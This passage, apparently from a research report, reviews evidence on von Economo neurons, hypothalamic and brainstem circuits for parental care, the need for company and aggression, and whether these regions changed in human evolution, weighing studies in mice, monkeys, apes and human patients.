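### The 2026 recordings

Living VENs are hard to obtain, because surgeons rarely remove tissue from the regions where these cells are common. Hodge and colleagues recorded from only three probable VENs, all from a woman whose surgeons had cut through the insula to reach a tumour. When the team injected the same current into the VENs and neighbouring pyramidal cells, the VENs fired fewer spikes and fired less regularly.

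In *Spindle neurons in human cortex possess distinctive firing properties and transcriptomic signatures*, Ke, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had far more material. They recorded from 134 cells in slices of human cortex, including both VENs and pyramidal cells, and measured gene activity in 124 cells. The VENs' axons came from the dendrite at the base, as the strict definition requires. The VENs were more excitable than expected from the earlier recordings. They fired strong bursts of spikes and showed persistent firing, which usually means that a neuron keeps firing after its input stops.

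The two results may be compatible. Hodge's team compared VENs with pyramidal cells that were probably not extratelencephalic, while Ke's team compared them with pyramidal cells that probably were. A cell can also respond readily to a brief input but fire slowly during a long one. Still, three cells from one patient are a weak basis for a general claim, so the newer recordings deserve more weight.

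Ke's team compared two kinds of human cell rather than the same cell in different species, so the results cannot show that the firing pattern is unique to humans. Fudan University (2026), where the project's leader works, nevertheless introduced the findings by asking what gives humans their cognitive edge. The results also don't show what a burst signals, which might be that a friend is angry or that the stomach is full.

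In the other large study, *An atlas of primate insular cortex reveals a signal-processing strategy* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Xiaolong Jiang of Baylor College of Medicine and colleagues in Guangzhou measured gene activity in 122,663 cells from the macaque anterior insula and sorted them into 78 types. They also recorded from individual neurons, stained them to see their shapes, and matched them to the types. They report that macaque VENs come in two subtypes. One has a long lower dendrite, often more than half a millimetre, and resembles extratelencephalic neurons. The other has a short lower dendrite and resembles corticothalamic neurons, which send signals to the thalamus. Of 29 VENs they matched by gene activity, 14 were of the extratelencephalic kind and 15 of the corticothalamic kind.

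Hodge and colleagues had found only one group, perhaps because they had so few VENs to sort. Ke and colleagues also found varied gene activity among human VENs, so people may have subtypes too. If half of human VENs resemble corticothalamic neurons, at most about half are good candidates for a link to the brainstem, because the others would send their output to the thalamus.

Liu and colleagues also examined how the axon's unusual position affects the cell. A neuron's spikes begin near the start of its axon. In a VEN, the axon starts on the lower dendrite, so a spike is broader and smaller by the time it reaches the cell body. When the team stimulated the deep layers of the cortex and recorded from pairs of neighbouring cells, VENs responded more strongly than pyramidal cells. In a computer model, moving the start of the axon from the cell body to the dendrite made the VEN fire more readily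 in response to input on that dendrite.

VENs had few connections with their neighbours. The team recorded from up to eight cells at a time, made one fire and looked for a response in the others. Pyramidal cells connected to other pyramidal cells in 24 of 503 tests, or nearly 5%. At that rate, the team should have found nine or ten connections in 200 tests from VENs to pyramidal cells, but it found none. It also found no connections from VENs to one another or to nearby inhibitory neurons, and only one in 200 tests from pyramidal cells to VENs. This fits the idea that VENs collect signals in the deep layers and send them a long way, taking little part in local processing. Slicing the tissue cuts some axons, but this should affect pyramidal cells too, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

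### Whether the axons reach the brainstem

Researchers usually propose two parts of the brainstem as VEN targets. The periaqueductal grey, in the midbrain, helps produce defensive reactions, calls and pain relief. The parabrachial nucleus, just below it, relays signals about pain, taste and the internal organs. If VENs reach these structures, cells in the learning subsystem act directly on the steering subsystem. Realising that one has offended a friend, which depends on a great deal of learning, could then quickly change one's heartbeat and breathing.

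The direct evidence comes from tracing experiments in macaques. Researchers inject a tracer into the suspected target, where the ends of axons take it up and carry it back to their cell bodies. If VENs in the insula then contain the tracer, their axons must reach the injected area. Evrard reports that in his group's experiments most VEN projections went to brainstem nuclei, including these two, rather than to other parts of the cortex. However, he relies partly on unpublished results and does not say how many VENs the tracer labelled.

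Other papers differ in how confidently they describe this evidence. In 2014, Cauda and colleagues treated the brainstem targets as a hypothesis. In 2022, Fuentealba-Villarroel and colleagues stated that VENs innervate both structures in monkeys. In 2026, Liu and colleagues, who had examined more macaque VENs than almost anyone else, wrote that the targets of both subtypes remain unknown.

VENs probably connect to the brainstem, though the evidence is indirect. They match mouse extratelencephalic neurons, and earlier tracing work showed that the part of the macaque insula containing VENs, or the area next to it, projects to the periaqueductal grey. But pyramidal cells far outnumber VENs there and could account for that projection. In people, activity in the VEN-containing part of the insula correlates with activity around the parabrachial nucleus, and this correlation almost disappears in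 coma. The two regions are therefore linked, but the link may run through several other cells.

VENs also have targets elsewhere in the cortex. Evrard's group found that some VENs in the macaque insula project to the opposite insula and to the anterior cingulate cortex on the same side. Fuentealba-Villarroel and colleagues note reports of projections in gorillas to the amygdala and to parts of the frontal and temporal lobes. A VEN may therefore send signals to other learning circuits as well as, or instead of, steering circuits.

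A connection from VENs to the brainstem would fit the hypothesis of altered links between the two subsystems, but it would not be new in humans, because macaques have VENs and mice have the same general type of cell. It could still be stronger in humans. The human section that Allman and colleagues plotted had nearly seven times as many VENs as the chimpanzee section, while the brain outside the cortex and striatum is only about twice as large in humans. If the sections are typical and the same fraction of VENs projects to the brainstem in both species, each target cell there could receive more VEN input in humans. Testing this would require counting the axons that reach the brainstem, but researchers cannot inject tracers into the brains of living people or, ethically, of living apes.

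## What the hypothalamus and brainstem contribute to social behaviour across mammals

Any signal from the cortex to the brainstem reaches circuits that already produce much of a mammal's social behaviour. Neuroscientists call a drive circuit "conserved" if several species inherited it from a common ancestor and still use it. To test whether a group of cells supplies a drive, they activate the cells to see whether the behaviour appears, then silence or destroy them to see whether it disappears. They have done this most thoroughly in mice.

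### Parental care

Virgin male mice often kill pups. Once they have mated and lived with a pregnant female, they carry stray pups back to the nest instead. According to *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals*, these males attack pups less during the pregnancy and not at all after the birth.

Parental behaviour depends heavily on the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus. Some neurons there make galanin, a small signalling protein, and many of these neurons become active when a mouse looks after pups. *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* reports that destroying them severely impaired parental care in both sexes. Virgin males became much less likely to attack pups when researchers activated these neurons using optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light.

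The galanin neurons control only part of parenting. Activating them made mice retrieve and groom pups but did not affect other parental acts, according to *Neural Contributions of the Hypothalamus to Parental Behaviour*. Destroying them made virgin females attack pups, but females that had mated did not attack, so something else probably restrains experienced females.

Hormones also adjust the galanin neurons. *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy* reports that pregnancy hormones must act on these neurons for female mice to begin parenting normally. *A Neuro-hormonal Circuit for Paternal Behavior Controlled by a Hypothalamic Network Oscillation* found that the hormone prolactin excited 11 of the 13 galanin neurons tested in virgin males. A species could therefore become more or less parental if these neurons gained or lost hormone receptors.

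Mice identify pups partly by pheromones, which the vomeronasal organ in the nose detects and signals to this circuit. Virgin males without this organ kill fewer pups. Adult humans have no working vomeronasal organ, so if galanin neurons also promote parental care in people, they must respond to other signs of a baby, such as its cry.

### The need for company

Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, looked for a social drive that works like hunger. They kept adult female mice alone for up to five days and then reunited them with a cage mate. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent with the cage mate. Isolation did not make the mice more interested in objects, and they showed no preference for strangers over familiar mice, so a general appetite for novelty doesn't explain the result.

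The team then recorded from the medial preoptic nucleus, in the same region as the galanin neurons. About a quarter of the neurons that responded, the "isolation neurons", were active while the mouse was alone and went quiet when it was with other mice again. Most of the others became active when the mouse was reunited with other mice. Neither hunger nor physical restraint activated the isolation neurons.

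Activating the isolation neurons made mice that already had company seek more of it. Mice also avoided places where light switched these neurons on, which suggests that the activity felt unpleasant. Silencing the neurons made isolated mice less eager for company when they met another mouse. Activating the reunion neurons also reduced this eagerness, and mice liked the places where this happened.

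Silencing the reunion neurons should have made isolated mice seek company for longer, but it did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that they silenced too few cells or that other circuits also signal when a mouse has had enough company. The evidence is therefore stronger for the neurons that signal a need for company than for those that signal that the need has been met.

The isolation neurons send axons to several places, with different effects. Activating the axons that run to the habenula, a small structure near the thalamus that processes unpleasant events, made mice avoid the place where this happened but did not make them more sociable. Activating those that run to the arcuate nucleus, which regulates appetite, made mice eat less but did not seem unpleasant. Evolution could perhaps change how unpleasant solitude is without changing how much animals seek company, or the reverse.

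Mice need touch to satisfy their social drive. Harvard Gazette's *Food, water — and a friendly face* (2025) reports that mice that could hear and smell their siblings through a perforated divider still behaved as if they had been isolated. After isolation, mice also preferred a tunnel lined with soft cloth to a bare plastic one. People can take comfort from a telephone call, so either the human drive responds to other signals or people learn to associate a voice with closer contact.

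In The Transmitter's *Soft touch quells loneliness in mice*, Catherine Dulac, who led the research, compares the circuit to a counter. Byrnes makes a similar comparison for the circuit that tracks a mouse's fights. Dulac's comparison works only for short separations, because mice start to dislike company after more than four weeks alone.

The six strains of mice that the team tested differed considerably in their response to isolation. FVB mice reacted strongly, while BALB/c and DBA mice reacted weakly or not at all. Breeders created these strains within roughly the last century, so the strength of a social drive can evidently change quickly. The genetic differences responsible may act on the preoptic neurons or somewhere else in the brain.

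### Social behaviour without most of the cortex

Removing the cortex is a more direct test of whether a behaviour needs it, because activating cells in an intact animal does not show this. Merker (2007), who argues that consciousness does not require a cortex, reviewed experiments on rats whose cortex had been removed. The rats could still groom, swim and defend themselves. They could mate with normal partners, although they left out some parts of mating and performed others abnormally. Females that had lost the cortex soon after they were born could raise pups to maturity.

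The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and others found in the 1990s that these rats also play. Young rats play by wrestling and trying to reach the nape of each other's neck. *The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior* reports that neither the rise and fall of play with age nor the range of moves depends on the cortex. Rats do need the cortex, especially its prefrontal part, to adjust their play to what a partner does and who that partner is. The urge to play therefore seems to come from below the cortex, but the ability to adapt to a particular companion, which is closer to what is unusual about humans, depends on the cortex.

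Removing the cortex does not isolate the steering subsystem, because the decorticate rats kept the striatum and cerebellum, which Byrnes counts as learning structures. The rats did as well as intact ones on several learning tests. Merker notes that some of the surviving behaviour depends on the striatum and nearby structures.

The closest human equivalent is hydranencephaly, a condition in which a baby loses most of the cortex, usually before birth, and fluid fills the space. In 2004, Merker spent a week with five families whose children had the condition, and he concluded that the children were conscious. The only earlier published assessment made in such children's homes, which covered four children, came to the same conclusion. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* quotes Merker's account.

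In *Consciousness without cortex*, Aleman and Merker (2014) later surveyed 108 caregivers through a parents' support group. Of those who answered each question, 89% said their child smiled, 91% that the child knew close family members, and 83% that the child could tell family from strangers. One wrote that a boy smiled at familiar voices but not at strangers'. Only 16% said their child took turns in play, and 14% that the child used any words meaningfully.

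Parents who volunteer for such a survey may read too much into a smile, and no independent observer checked their answers. But the parents did not credit the children with every ability, and their figures for words and turn-taking were low. Severe movement problems could have kept the children from showing some abilities, so the survey cannot show exactly which abilities need a cortex.

A more serious objection is that some cortex often remains. *Hydranencephaly* mentions a preserved rim that may cause some of the children's seizures, and Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* describes the children Merker watched as having lost nearly all of their cortex. The surviving tissue is often in visual areas at the back of the brain. Yet 93% of caregivers said their child could hear, and only 31% gave an unqualified yes when asked whether the child could see. If the remaining cortex produced the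 children's responses, one would expect them to see better than they hear. But damage to the eyes or optic nerves could also explain the poor sight, so researchers would need to compare each child's behaviour with a scan of that child's brain.

Smiling may be innate, but recognising a grandmother's voice takes learning. The children must have learned this either in their remaining cortex or in other structures, such as the amygdala and cerebellum. The children's recognition of their families is therefore not evidence that the hypothalamus and brainstem can recognise individuals by themselves.

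### Newborns and faces

Newborns show a social preference before they have had much chance to learn one. Within an hour of birth, they turn towards faces and towards patterns of three dark squares placed like two eyes and a mouth. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* describes the two-process theory that John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed in 1991 to explain this. An innate mechanism below the cortex, Conspec, detects the rough layout of a face and directs the baby's gaze to it. A second mechanism in the cortex, Conlern, then learns to recognise individual faces. The theory fits Byrnes's division well, because a steering circuit would determine what the cortex learns about.

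The proposed route runs from the superior colliculus through the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, to the amygdala. *Fast Detector/First Responder* argues that structures below the cortex probably control where newborns look, because the cortex is still immature. There is also evidence from animals. Infant monkeys that had never seen a face reacted more strongly to pictures of faces than of objects, and newly hatched chicks prefer face-like patterns. *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection*, which cites these experiments, reports a crude face template in the monkey's superior colliculus.

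Critics doubt that newborns have a mechanism specifically for faces, because newborns also prefer other top-heavy patterns, meaning those with more elements in the upper half. By three months, babies still prefer faces but no longer prefer top-heavy patterns, according to *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*, so experience may turn a general preference into a social one. The same paper reports that newborns prefer open eyes to closed ones and a direct gaze to an averted one. A preference for top-heavy patterns does not easily explain this, since closing the eyes hardly changes how top-heavy a face is.

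The location of the mechanism behind infants' early attraction to faces is also uncertain. *Research evidence from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress* cites recordings of electrical activity in infants' brains that suggest cortical face areas are involved, as well as the route below the cortex. If the cortex already responds to faces at birth, it may not need a separate circuit to direct it to them. But chicks and monkeys have similar preferences, so this attraction is unlikely to be what changed in humans.

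### Stimulating the human hypothalamus and midbrain

Most direct evidence about hypothalamic and brainstem circuits in people comes from patients who have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Attack is the easiest behaviour to compare between people and other animals. In mice, silencing a small part of the ventromedial hypothalamus stops males from attacking each other, and activating it makes them attack females and even objects, according to *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression*. Electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus has also provoked attacks in rats, cats and monkeys.

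Stimulating a similar place in people has produced different results. In *Complex negative emotions induced by electrical stimulation of the human hypothalamus*, Parvizi, Veit and colleagues (2022) reported that one patient felt profound shame, sadness and fear, but no rage. They varied the current and included sham stimulation to check the effect. Wilent, Oh and colleagues described a panic attack in another patient in *Induction of panic attack by stimulation of the ventromedial hypothalamus*. *Aggressive behavior induced by intraoperative stimulation in the triangle of Sano* (2002) reported that a third patient, a man with Parkinson's disease, briefly became aggressive when surgeons tested an electrode further back, in the posteromedial hypothalamic region.

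Shame is closely tied to what other people think, so the patient's response might mean that the human hypothalamus contributes directly to concern for reputation. But the stimulation also produced responses in the amygdala, the insula and several parts of the frontal cortex, so the patient may have felt a general distress that the cortex interpreted as shame. One case is not enough to distinguish these possibilities. Cats also cannot report what they feel during an attack, so the difference between species may be smaller than it looks.

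Larger groups of patients mostly report bodily effects. *Mapping autonomic, mood and cognitive effects of hypothalamic region deep brain stimulation* (Neudorfer, Elias and colleagues) catalogued 627 immediate responses to stimulation in 58 people with mild Alzheimer's disease. More than half of the responses were a racing heart or a feeling of warmth, though some patients felt fear.

Surgeons have also used long-term stimulation to reduce aggression. *Multi-centre analysis of networks and genes modulated by hypothalamic stimulation* (Gouveia, Germann and colleagues, 2023) pooled data from 33 patients with electrodes in the posterior hypothalamus. All had intellectual disabilities, and many had epilepsy or autism. Their aggression scores, based on caregivers' answers, fell by 75% on average, and 30 patients improved by more than 30%.

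There was no untreated comparison group, so some of the improvement may reflect expectation or other care. The posterior hypothalamus also helps regulate wakefulness and stress responses, so stimulation there may have calmed patients without acting on aggression specifically. Mofatteh, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Deep brain stimulation of the hypothalamic region*, reviewed 34 studies with 412 patients, 100 treated for aggression and 238 for severe headaches. Most of the studies targeted the posterior hypothalamus, and its use for both conditions makes it an unlikely site for a circuit devoted to attack.

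The clearest match between humans and other animals comes from the periaqueductal grey, one of the proposed targets of von Economo neurons. In other animals, it slows the heart when they freeze under threat. Klaassen, de Voogd and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulation of the human periaqueductal gray induces threat bradycardia*, tested a 53-year-old man who had an electrode there for chronic pain. He saw two faces, one of which meant he might receive a shock. Stimulation increased the slowing of his heart when he saw that face, compared with the safe one. Two months later, stimulation a few millimetres away, at the edge of the structure, had no significant effect.

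The man reported little fear in any condition, so stimulation may have strengthened the reflex without making him more afraid. But he was only one patient, and Klaassen and colleagues analysed the two sessions separately. A significant effect at one site and a non-significant effect at another do not prove that the sites differ.

### What humans share with mice

Humans and mice both have a hypothalamus, periaqueductal grey and superior colliculus, in corresponding places and with many similar connections. Many human hypothalamic neurons also resemble mouse neurons in their gene activity, which is direct evidence that the two species share cell types. There is much less evidence that the circuits do the same job in humans as in mice.

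The same cells can have different effects even within one species. *Neuroendocrine regulation of female aggression* describes neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus that increased aggression when researchers activated them in Swiss mice. Activating them in virgin females of the C57 strain produced mounting but no attack, although C57 mothers responded much as Swiss mothers did. *Female mouse tears contain an anti-aggression pheromone* summarises another experiment, in which weak activation of similar neurons produced mounting and stronger activation produced attack. Finding the same type of neuron in a human brain therefore does not show what behaviour it controls there.

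Electrodes used in humans are also much less precise than optogenetics. Each contact on the electrode that Klaassen and colleagues used is 1.5 millimetres long, while the attack site in a mouse is 0.7 millimetres from front to back. The human site is probably larger, but *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression* notes that electric current also activates nerve fibres passing through from elsewhere. In *Understanding the control of instinctive behaviour*, an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2018), the neuroscientist Cornelius Gross explains that ordinary functional imaging is little help because the hypothalamus is too small to show clearly. Gross also suspects that the pathways through which people become aware of these internal states may differ from those in rodents.

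The human stimulation cases concern fear, aggression and bodily arousal, and none tested parental care or the wish for company. *Neural Circuits of Social and Physiological Needs* (2025), a review from Dulac's group, cites growing evidence that people, like other animals, need company much as they need food and sleep. That evidence does not identify the cells responsible. People may miss company because of preoptic neurons like those in mice, because the cortex has learned what company brings, or both.

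## Whether the human hypothalamus and brainstem have changed

Humans and mice share much of the hypothalamus and brainstem, but this doesn't show whether these regions changed after the human line split from that of chimpanzees and bonobos. Finding out requires measurements from apes, and few exist. The best sign of a change comes from *Single-cell-resolution transcriptome map of human, chimpanzee, bonobo, and macaque brains*, which reports that the hypothalamus is one of the regions where gene activity evolved rapidly in humans.

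### Gene activity in human and ape tissue

The team took 422 samples from 33 brain regions, with only three or four brains per species. It measured the activity of 11,176 genes and kept the 2,801 whose differences between species varied from region to region. For each region, it divided the number of human-specific differences by the number of chimpanzee-specific ones, and did the same with bonobos. A region with 800 human-specific differences and 500 chimpanzee-specific ones, for example, has a ratio of 1.6. Both lineages have had the same time to change since they split, so a ratio well above 1 means gene activity changed faster in the human lineage.

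The hypothalamus, like most neocortical areas and the cerebellum, had a substantial excess of human-specific differences, but the thalamus and striatum did not. This counts against the idea that the human cortex changed while everything beneath it stayed the same. However, the ratio compares the human hypothalamus with an ape's hypothalamus, not with the human cortex. Across all four species, gene activity changed faster in the cortex than in the regions below it.

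The team measured the hypothalamus only in bulk, averaging over all the cells in each sample. It sequenced individual cell nuclei from just three regions: the anterior cingulate cortex, the caudate nucleus (part of the striatum) and the cerebellum. In all three, the human excess was largest in astrocytes and in the immature cells that later insulate nerve fibres, both of which are glia, the brain's supporting cells. It tended to be smaller in neurons. If the hypothalamus follows the same pattern, much of its rapid evolution may have been in glia, which would not necessarily alter any drive.

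A bulk measurement can also differ between species because the samples contain different proportions of cell types, even if the cells themselves are the same. Suppose a gene is active only in neurons, which make up 40% of the cells in an ape's sample but 30% in a human's. The gene's measured activity would be a quarter lower in the human sample, even if it were equally active in every neuron. Such a difference in proportions is realistic, because earlier work had found fewer neurons per glial cell in humans than in other primates.

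Glia are probably not the whole explanation. Genes with human-specific activity in more than ten regions tended to help neurons signal to each other. Bulk samples can also miss changes in neurons. On average, more than two-thirds of the differences the team found in individual cell nuclei did not show up in bulk tissue from the same region. The human hypothalamus may therefore contain neuronal changes that nobody has detected.

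Another difficulty is that the animals and people had lived very differently. The chimpanzees came from a research centre in Texas, the bonobos from a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo and the macaques from a laboratory colony. The hypothalamus responds to diet. *From identity to function* (Littleton, Tadross and Yeo, 2025) describes an atlas of the macaque hypothalamus in which obesity and diabetes altered the activity of many genes, including some in neurons that control appetite, but left the proportions of the different neurons much the same. Some of the human excess could therefore reflect living conditions rather than evolution.

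There is also no sign that natural selection caused the bulk differences. In the single-nucleus data, genes with human-specific activity lay near human accelerated regions more often than expected by chance, but in the bulk data they did not. The hypothalamus result is good evidence that gene activity there differs between humans and apes, but weak evidence that a drive has changed. It is even weaker evidence that a social drive has changed, because the hypothalamus also controls body temperature, growth and puberty.

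### Human cell types without a match in mice

Single-cell atlases can show which hypothalamic neurons differ between species, but human atlases have mostly been compared with mouse ones. In *Single-cell genomics reveals region-specific developmental trajectories underlying neuronal diversity* (2023), Herb, Glover and colleagues combined data on 241,096 cells from human fetuses and adults. They sorted the adult neurons, which came from three men, into 108 types. For each type, they looked for a mouse type with similar marker genes, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. All but three human types had a mouse counterpart with a score above 0.8.

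The results from HYPOMAP, a larger atlas of the adult hypothalamus, seem very different. In *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus*, Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues (2025) analysed 433,369 nuclei from 11 donors and divided the neurons into 413 clusters. They found no mouse match for 131 of them (32%). They attribute this partly to the human and mouse samples covering different parts of the hypothalamus, but in the middle of the hypothalamus, which both had sampled well, a similar proportion of human clusters (30 of 91) had no match.

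Most of the gap between 3% and 32% probably comes from how finely each team divided the cells. Two species can share a broad type of neuron and still differ in its subdivisions. The number of subdivisions also depends on how many cells a team collects. A well-known hunger neuron forms five clusters in the mouse data and one in HYPOMAP, but the mouse data included 5,244 of these cells and the human data only 373. Tadross and colleagues sensibly decline to conclude that the mouse cells are more varied.

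The atlases agree more closely that matching neurons in humans and mice can respond to different signals. In HYPOMAP, one group of human appetite-suppressing neurons has receptors for both leptin, a hormone from fat, and GLP-1, the gut hormone that some obesity drugs imitate. In mice, the two receptors are on separate groups. However, Herb and colleagues did not detect the GLP-1 receptor on these human neurons. They suggest that its activity may have been too low for their method. The same could be true of receptors for social hormones.

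Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Transcriptional conservation and evolutionary divergence of cell types across mammalian hypothalamus development*, found that the signals that organize the developing hypothalamus are much the same in humans and mice. But one type of neuron was more common in humans, and genes involved in neuromodulation were more active in human neurons. Two types of hormone-releasing neuron may also be in different places in the two species, and dopamine neurons used different combinations of chemical messengers.

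The Chinese Academy of Sciences describes these differences as adaptive. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Sheds Light on Development and Evolution of the Human Hypothalamus* (2025) connects them with "advanced social cognition and behavioral flexibility". A comparison of human and mouse cells cannot support that claim, because it does not measure social cognition or show whether a chimpanzee fetus would have the same neurons.

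Few of these differences are likely to be human-specific, judging roughly by the ages of the lineages. The human and mouse lines have each evolved separately for about 90 million years, or 180 million years in total. The human line has been separate from that of chimpanzees and bonobos for only about 6.5 million years, or 3.6% of that total. If clusters appeared and disappeared at a steady rate, only about one of the 30 unmatched clusters in the middle of the hypothalamus would have arisen since then. If mice had lost none and the human line had gained all 30, the figure would be about two. The rate was surely not steady, so a burst of change in human ancestors remains possible, but the number of differences between humans and mice is not evidence of one.

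Comparing humans with monkeys can rule out some apparent human novelties. Littleton and colleagues describe a macaque atlas of 465,632 hypothalamic cells. In mice, neurons make the signalling molecule neurotensin, but in humans the cells lining the brain's fluid-filled spaces make it. Macaques have the human pattern, so it is not unique to humans. Macaque data alone cannot show that a trait is unique to humans, because a trait that macaques lack may still be common to all the great apes.

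As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a single-cell atlas of a non-human ape's hypothalamus or brainstem. Littleton and colleagues plot the single-cell studies of the hypothalamus published by 2025, all of which used cells from humans, macaques or mice. *A multimodal brain cell atlas across adult macaque lifespan* (2026) covers nearly three million nuclei from eight brain regions, but only in macaques. Chimpanzee work has concentrated on the cortex. *Spatial and single-nucleus transcriptomic profile of a chimpanzee frontal pole* maps 29 cell types at the front of one animal's brain. NeMO Archive's *Human and Mammalian Brain Atlas*, a public collection of data from an American brain-mapping programme, lists chimpanzee nuclei from two regions, both in the cortex.

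### A midbrain cell type older than humans

Similar caution applies to the brainstem. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* remarks that the midbrain has recently gained new cell types, but the study that Chen and Macosko cite for this does not show that humans have midbrain neurons that apes lack.

In *Single-cell genomic profiling of human dopamine neurons* (2022), Kamath, Abdulraouf and colleagues were mainly looking for the cells that die in Parkinson's disease. They examined the substantia nigra, a part of the midbrain that contains many dopamine neurons, and sorted the human dopamine neurons into ten types. To find out how long ago these types evolved, they compared human cells with cells from four other species, including macaques, rodents and tree shrews (small mammals related to primates).

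One of the eight groups in the combined data contained cells only from humans and macaques. Kamath and colleagues then searched the mouse midbrain for dopamine neurons with two of the group's marker genes and found none. This cell type therefore seems to be new in primates, but it is probably at least as old as the common ancestor of humans and macaques. Chimpanzees and bonobos presumably have it too, unless their ancestors lost it.

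The finding supports part of Chen and Macosko's argument, since it suggests that evolution can add a cell type to an old part of the brainstem within tens of millions of years. But it is a single case, and a new type of dopamine neuron does not necessarily produce a new drive. The cells might send an existing reward signal to a different part of the striatum, or help control movement.

### Oxytocin and vasopressin

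Apes have contributed more to research on oxytocin and vasopressin, two hormones that hypothalamic neurons make and also release within the brain. Both hormones influence bonding, communication and aggression in many vertebrates. Humans have the same form of oxytocin as most other mammals, so any change in the human oxytocin system must involve something else, such as how much oxytocin neurons release, where their fibres run or which cells have receptors for it.

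Such changes can be chemically tiny. Mustoe, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Leu8 and Pro8 oxytocin agonism differs across human, macaque, and marmoset*, describe a version of oxytocin in marmosets that differs from the usual one in a single amino acid. Among the species compared, this version is correlated with monogamy and litter size. The marmoset's vasopressin receptor also binds oxytocin about ten times less strongly than the human or macaque receptor does. These differences show that a social signalling system can change within the primates without any visible change in anatomy, though the correlation does not prove that the new oxytocin made marmosets monogamous.

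Rogers Flattery, Coppeto and colleagues (2022), in *Distribution of brain oxytocin and vasopressin V1a receptors in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, mapped the receptors in seven chimpanzee brains by applying radioactive molecules that stick to them and recording where the radioactivity collected. Oxytocin receptors appeared in the hypothalamus, the substantia nigra, part of the amygdala and the lateral septum, a structure near the middle of the brain that is closely connected to the hypothalamus. In macaques, according to the review *Oxytocin and vasopressin*, the receptors are densest in areas that include the hypothalamus, the superior colliculus and the nucleus basalis, which supplies much of the cortex's acetylcholine.

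In the dissertation *Evolution of the Oxytocin and Vasopressin Systems in Humans and Great Apes*, Rogers reported that chimpanzees have a lower density of receptors for both hormones in the brain's reward areas than humans do. Rogers suggested that this difference may relate to pair-bonding, since humans form lasting bonds with mates and chimpanzees do not. More receptors in these areas could make a familiar partner's company more rewarding.

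This is probably the most direct evidence of a human change in a system that starts in the hypothalamus and affects social life, but it has serious weaknesses. The human figures came from earlier publications, so differences in tissue handling or in the radioactive molecules could explain some of the gap. *Oxytocin and vasopressin* describes the human data as limited and notes criticism of the methods. The review does not name the reward areas among the macaque's densest, which would fit a rise on the human line, but a proper test would measure all the species in the same way and include bonobos. Rogers traced the cells and fibres containing the two hormones in bonobos, but mapped the receptors only in chimpanzees.

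Even if the difference is real, it may not be a change in the hypothalamus. Some of the brain's main reward areas are in the striatum, which belongs to Byrnes's learning subsystem. Extra receptors there would make learning circuits respond more strongly to an old hypothalamic signal, which fits the hypothesis of altered links or gains better than the hypothesis of an altered drive. Pair-bonding is also a poor proxy for the traits that most need explaining, since a person can be devoted to a partner and hostile to strangers.

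HYPOMAP contains another possible difference, in the hypothalamus itself. In one human cluster that probably makes vasopressin, the oxytocin gene was active together with two other genes, whereas in mice the three genes mark different cells. Gene activity alone does not show that human neurons release the two hormones together, but if they do, the effects of each would be harder to separate. The difference could also have evolved long before humans did.

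Similar behaviour can come from different circuits. *Neural correlates of mating system diversity*, which compares receptors in monogamous and non-monogamous lemurs, quotes a 2004 warning by the neuroscientists Larry Young and Zuoxin Wang that different species may have evolved pair bonds through different circuits. So even if human receptors resembled those of a monogamous rodent, human bonds might not work in the same way.

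### How small a change could be

Researchers could easily have missed a change in human drives, because the cells responsible might be very few. If humans had evolved a new group of 5,000 hypothalamic neurons that made other people's approval rewarding, those cells would be only about one in 17 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons.

To estimate how visible the new group would be, we can assume the hypothalamus has 10,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, a round figure chosen for illustration. The group would fill half a cubic millimetre. At the lower of the two volume estimates, 0.83 cubic centimetres, the whole human hypothalamus would have about 8.3 million neurons, and the new group would be 0.06% of them.

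| Method | What 5,000 new neurons would add |
|---|---|
| Measuring the volume of the hypothalamus | 0.06% |
| Structural scan with 1 mm resolution | Half of one volume element |
| Functional scan with 2–3 mm resolution | 2–6% of one volume element |
| Single-nucleus atlas with 166,475 neurons, as in HYPOMAP | About 100 nuclei |
| Single-nucleus sample of 7,337 nuclei, the ape study's average per species and region | About 2 nuclei |

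The new cells would increase the volume by less than a thousandth, which nobody could detect when published estimates of that volume differ almost fivefold. A scan would be little better, because the new cells would share a voxel with thousands of others that do something else.

The last row assumes that neurons make up 38% of the nuclei, as in HYPOMAP. Two nuclei would look like noise. A hundred might be enough to identify the new neurons if their gene expression were very distinctive, but not if they closely resembled their neighbours. HYPOMAP contains 102 tanycytes, a distinctive kind of glial cell, and Tadross and colleagues could recognise them but not divide them into subtypes. If the hypothalamus has more neurons than assumed here, the expected number of nuclei from the new neurons would be lower still.

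The bulk samples from apes would probably have missed such a group too. The team extracted RNA from 10 milligrams of tissue per sample, a little over 1% of a hypothalamus of this size. They could have detected the new neurons only if that tissue included the half cubic millimetre that contained them.

A group this small could still matter. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* points out that most cell types in the steering regions are rare, and that a 30% loss from a population of a few thousand might cause symptoms yet fall within the error of ordinary counting. Chen and Macosko note that the two best-known losses of brainstem neurons, in Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease, involve pigmented cells visible to the naked eye, and they suspect that this is partly why researchers found them. The same bias could affect the search for human novelties, since a larger cortex is easy to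 see on a scan.

A change in the receptors or firing of existing neurons might not show up in volumes or cell counts. Detecting it would require measuring gene activity, connections or firing in the right cells.

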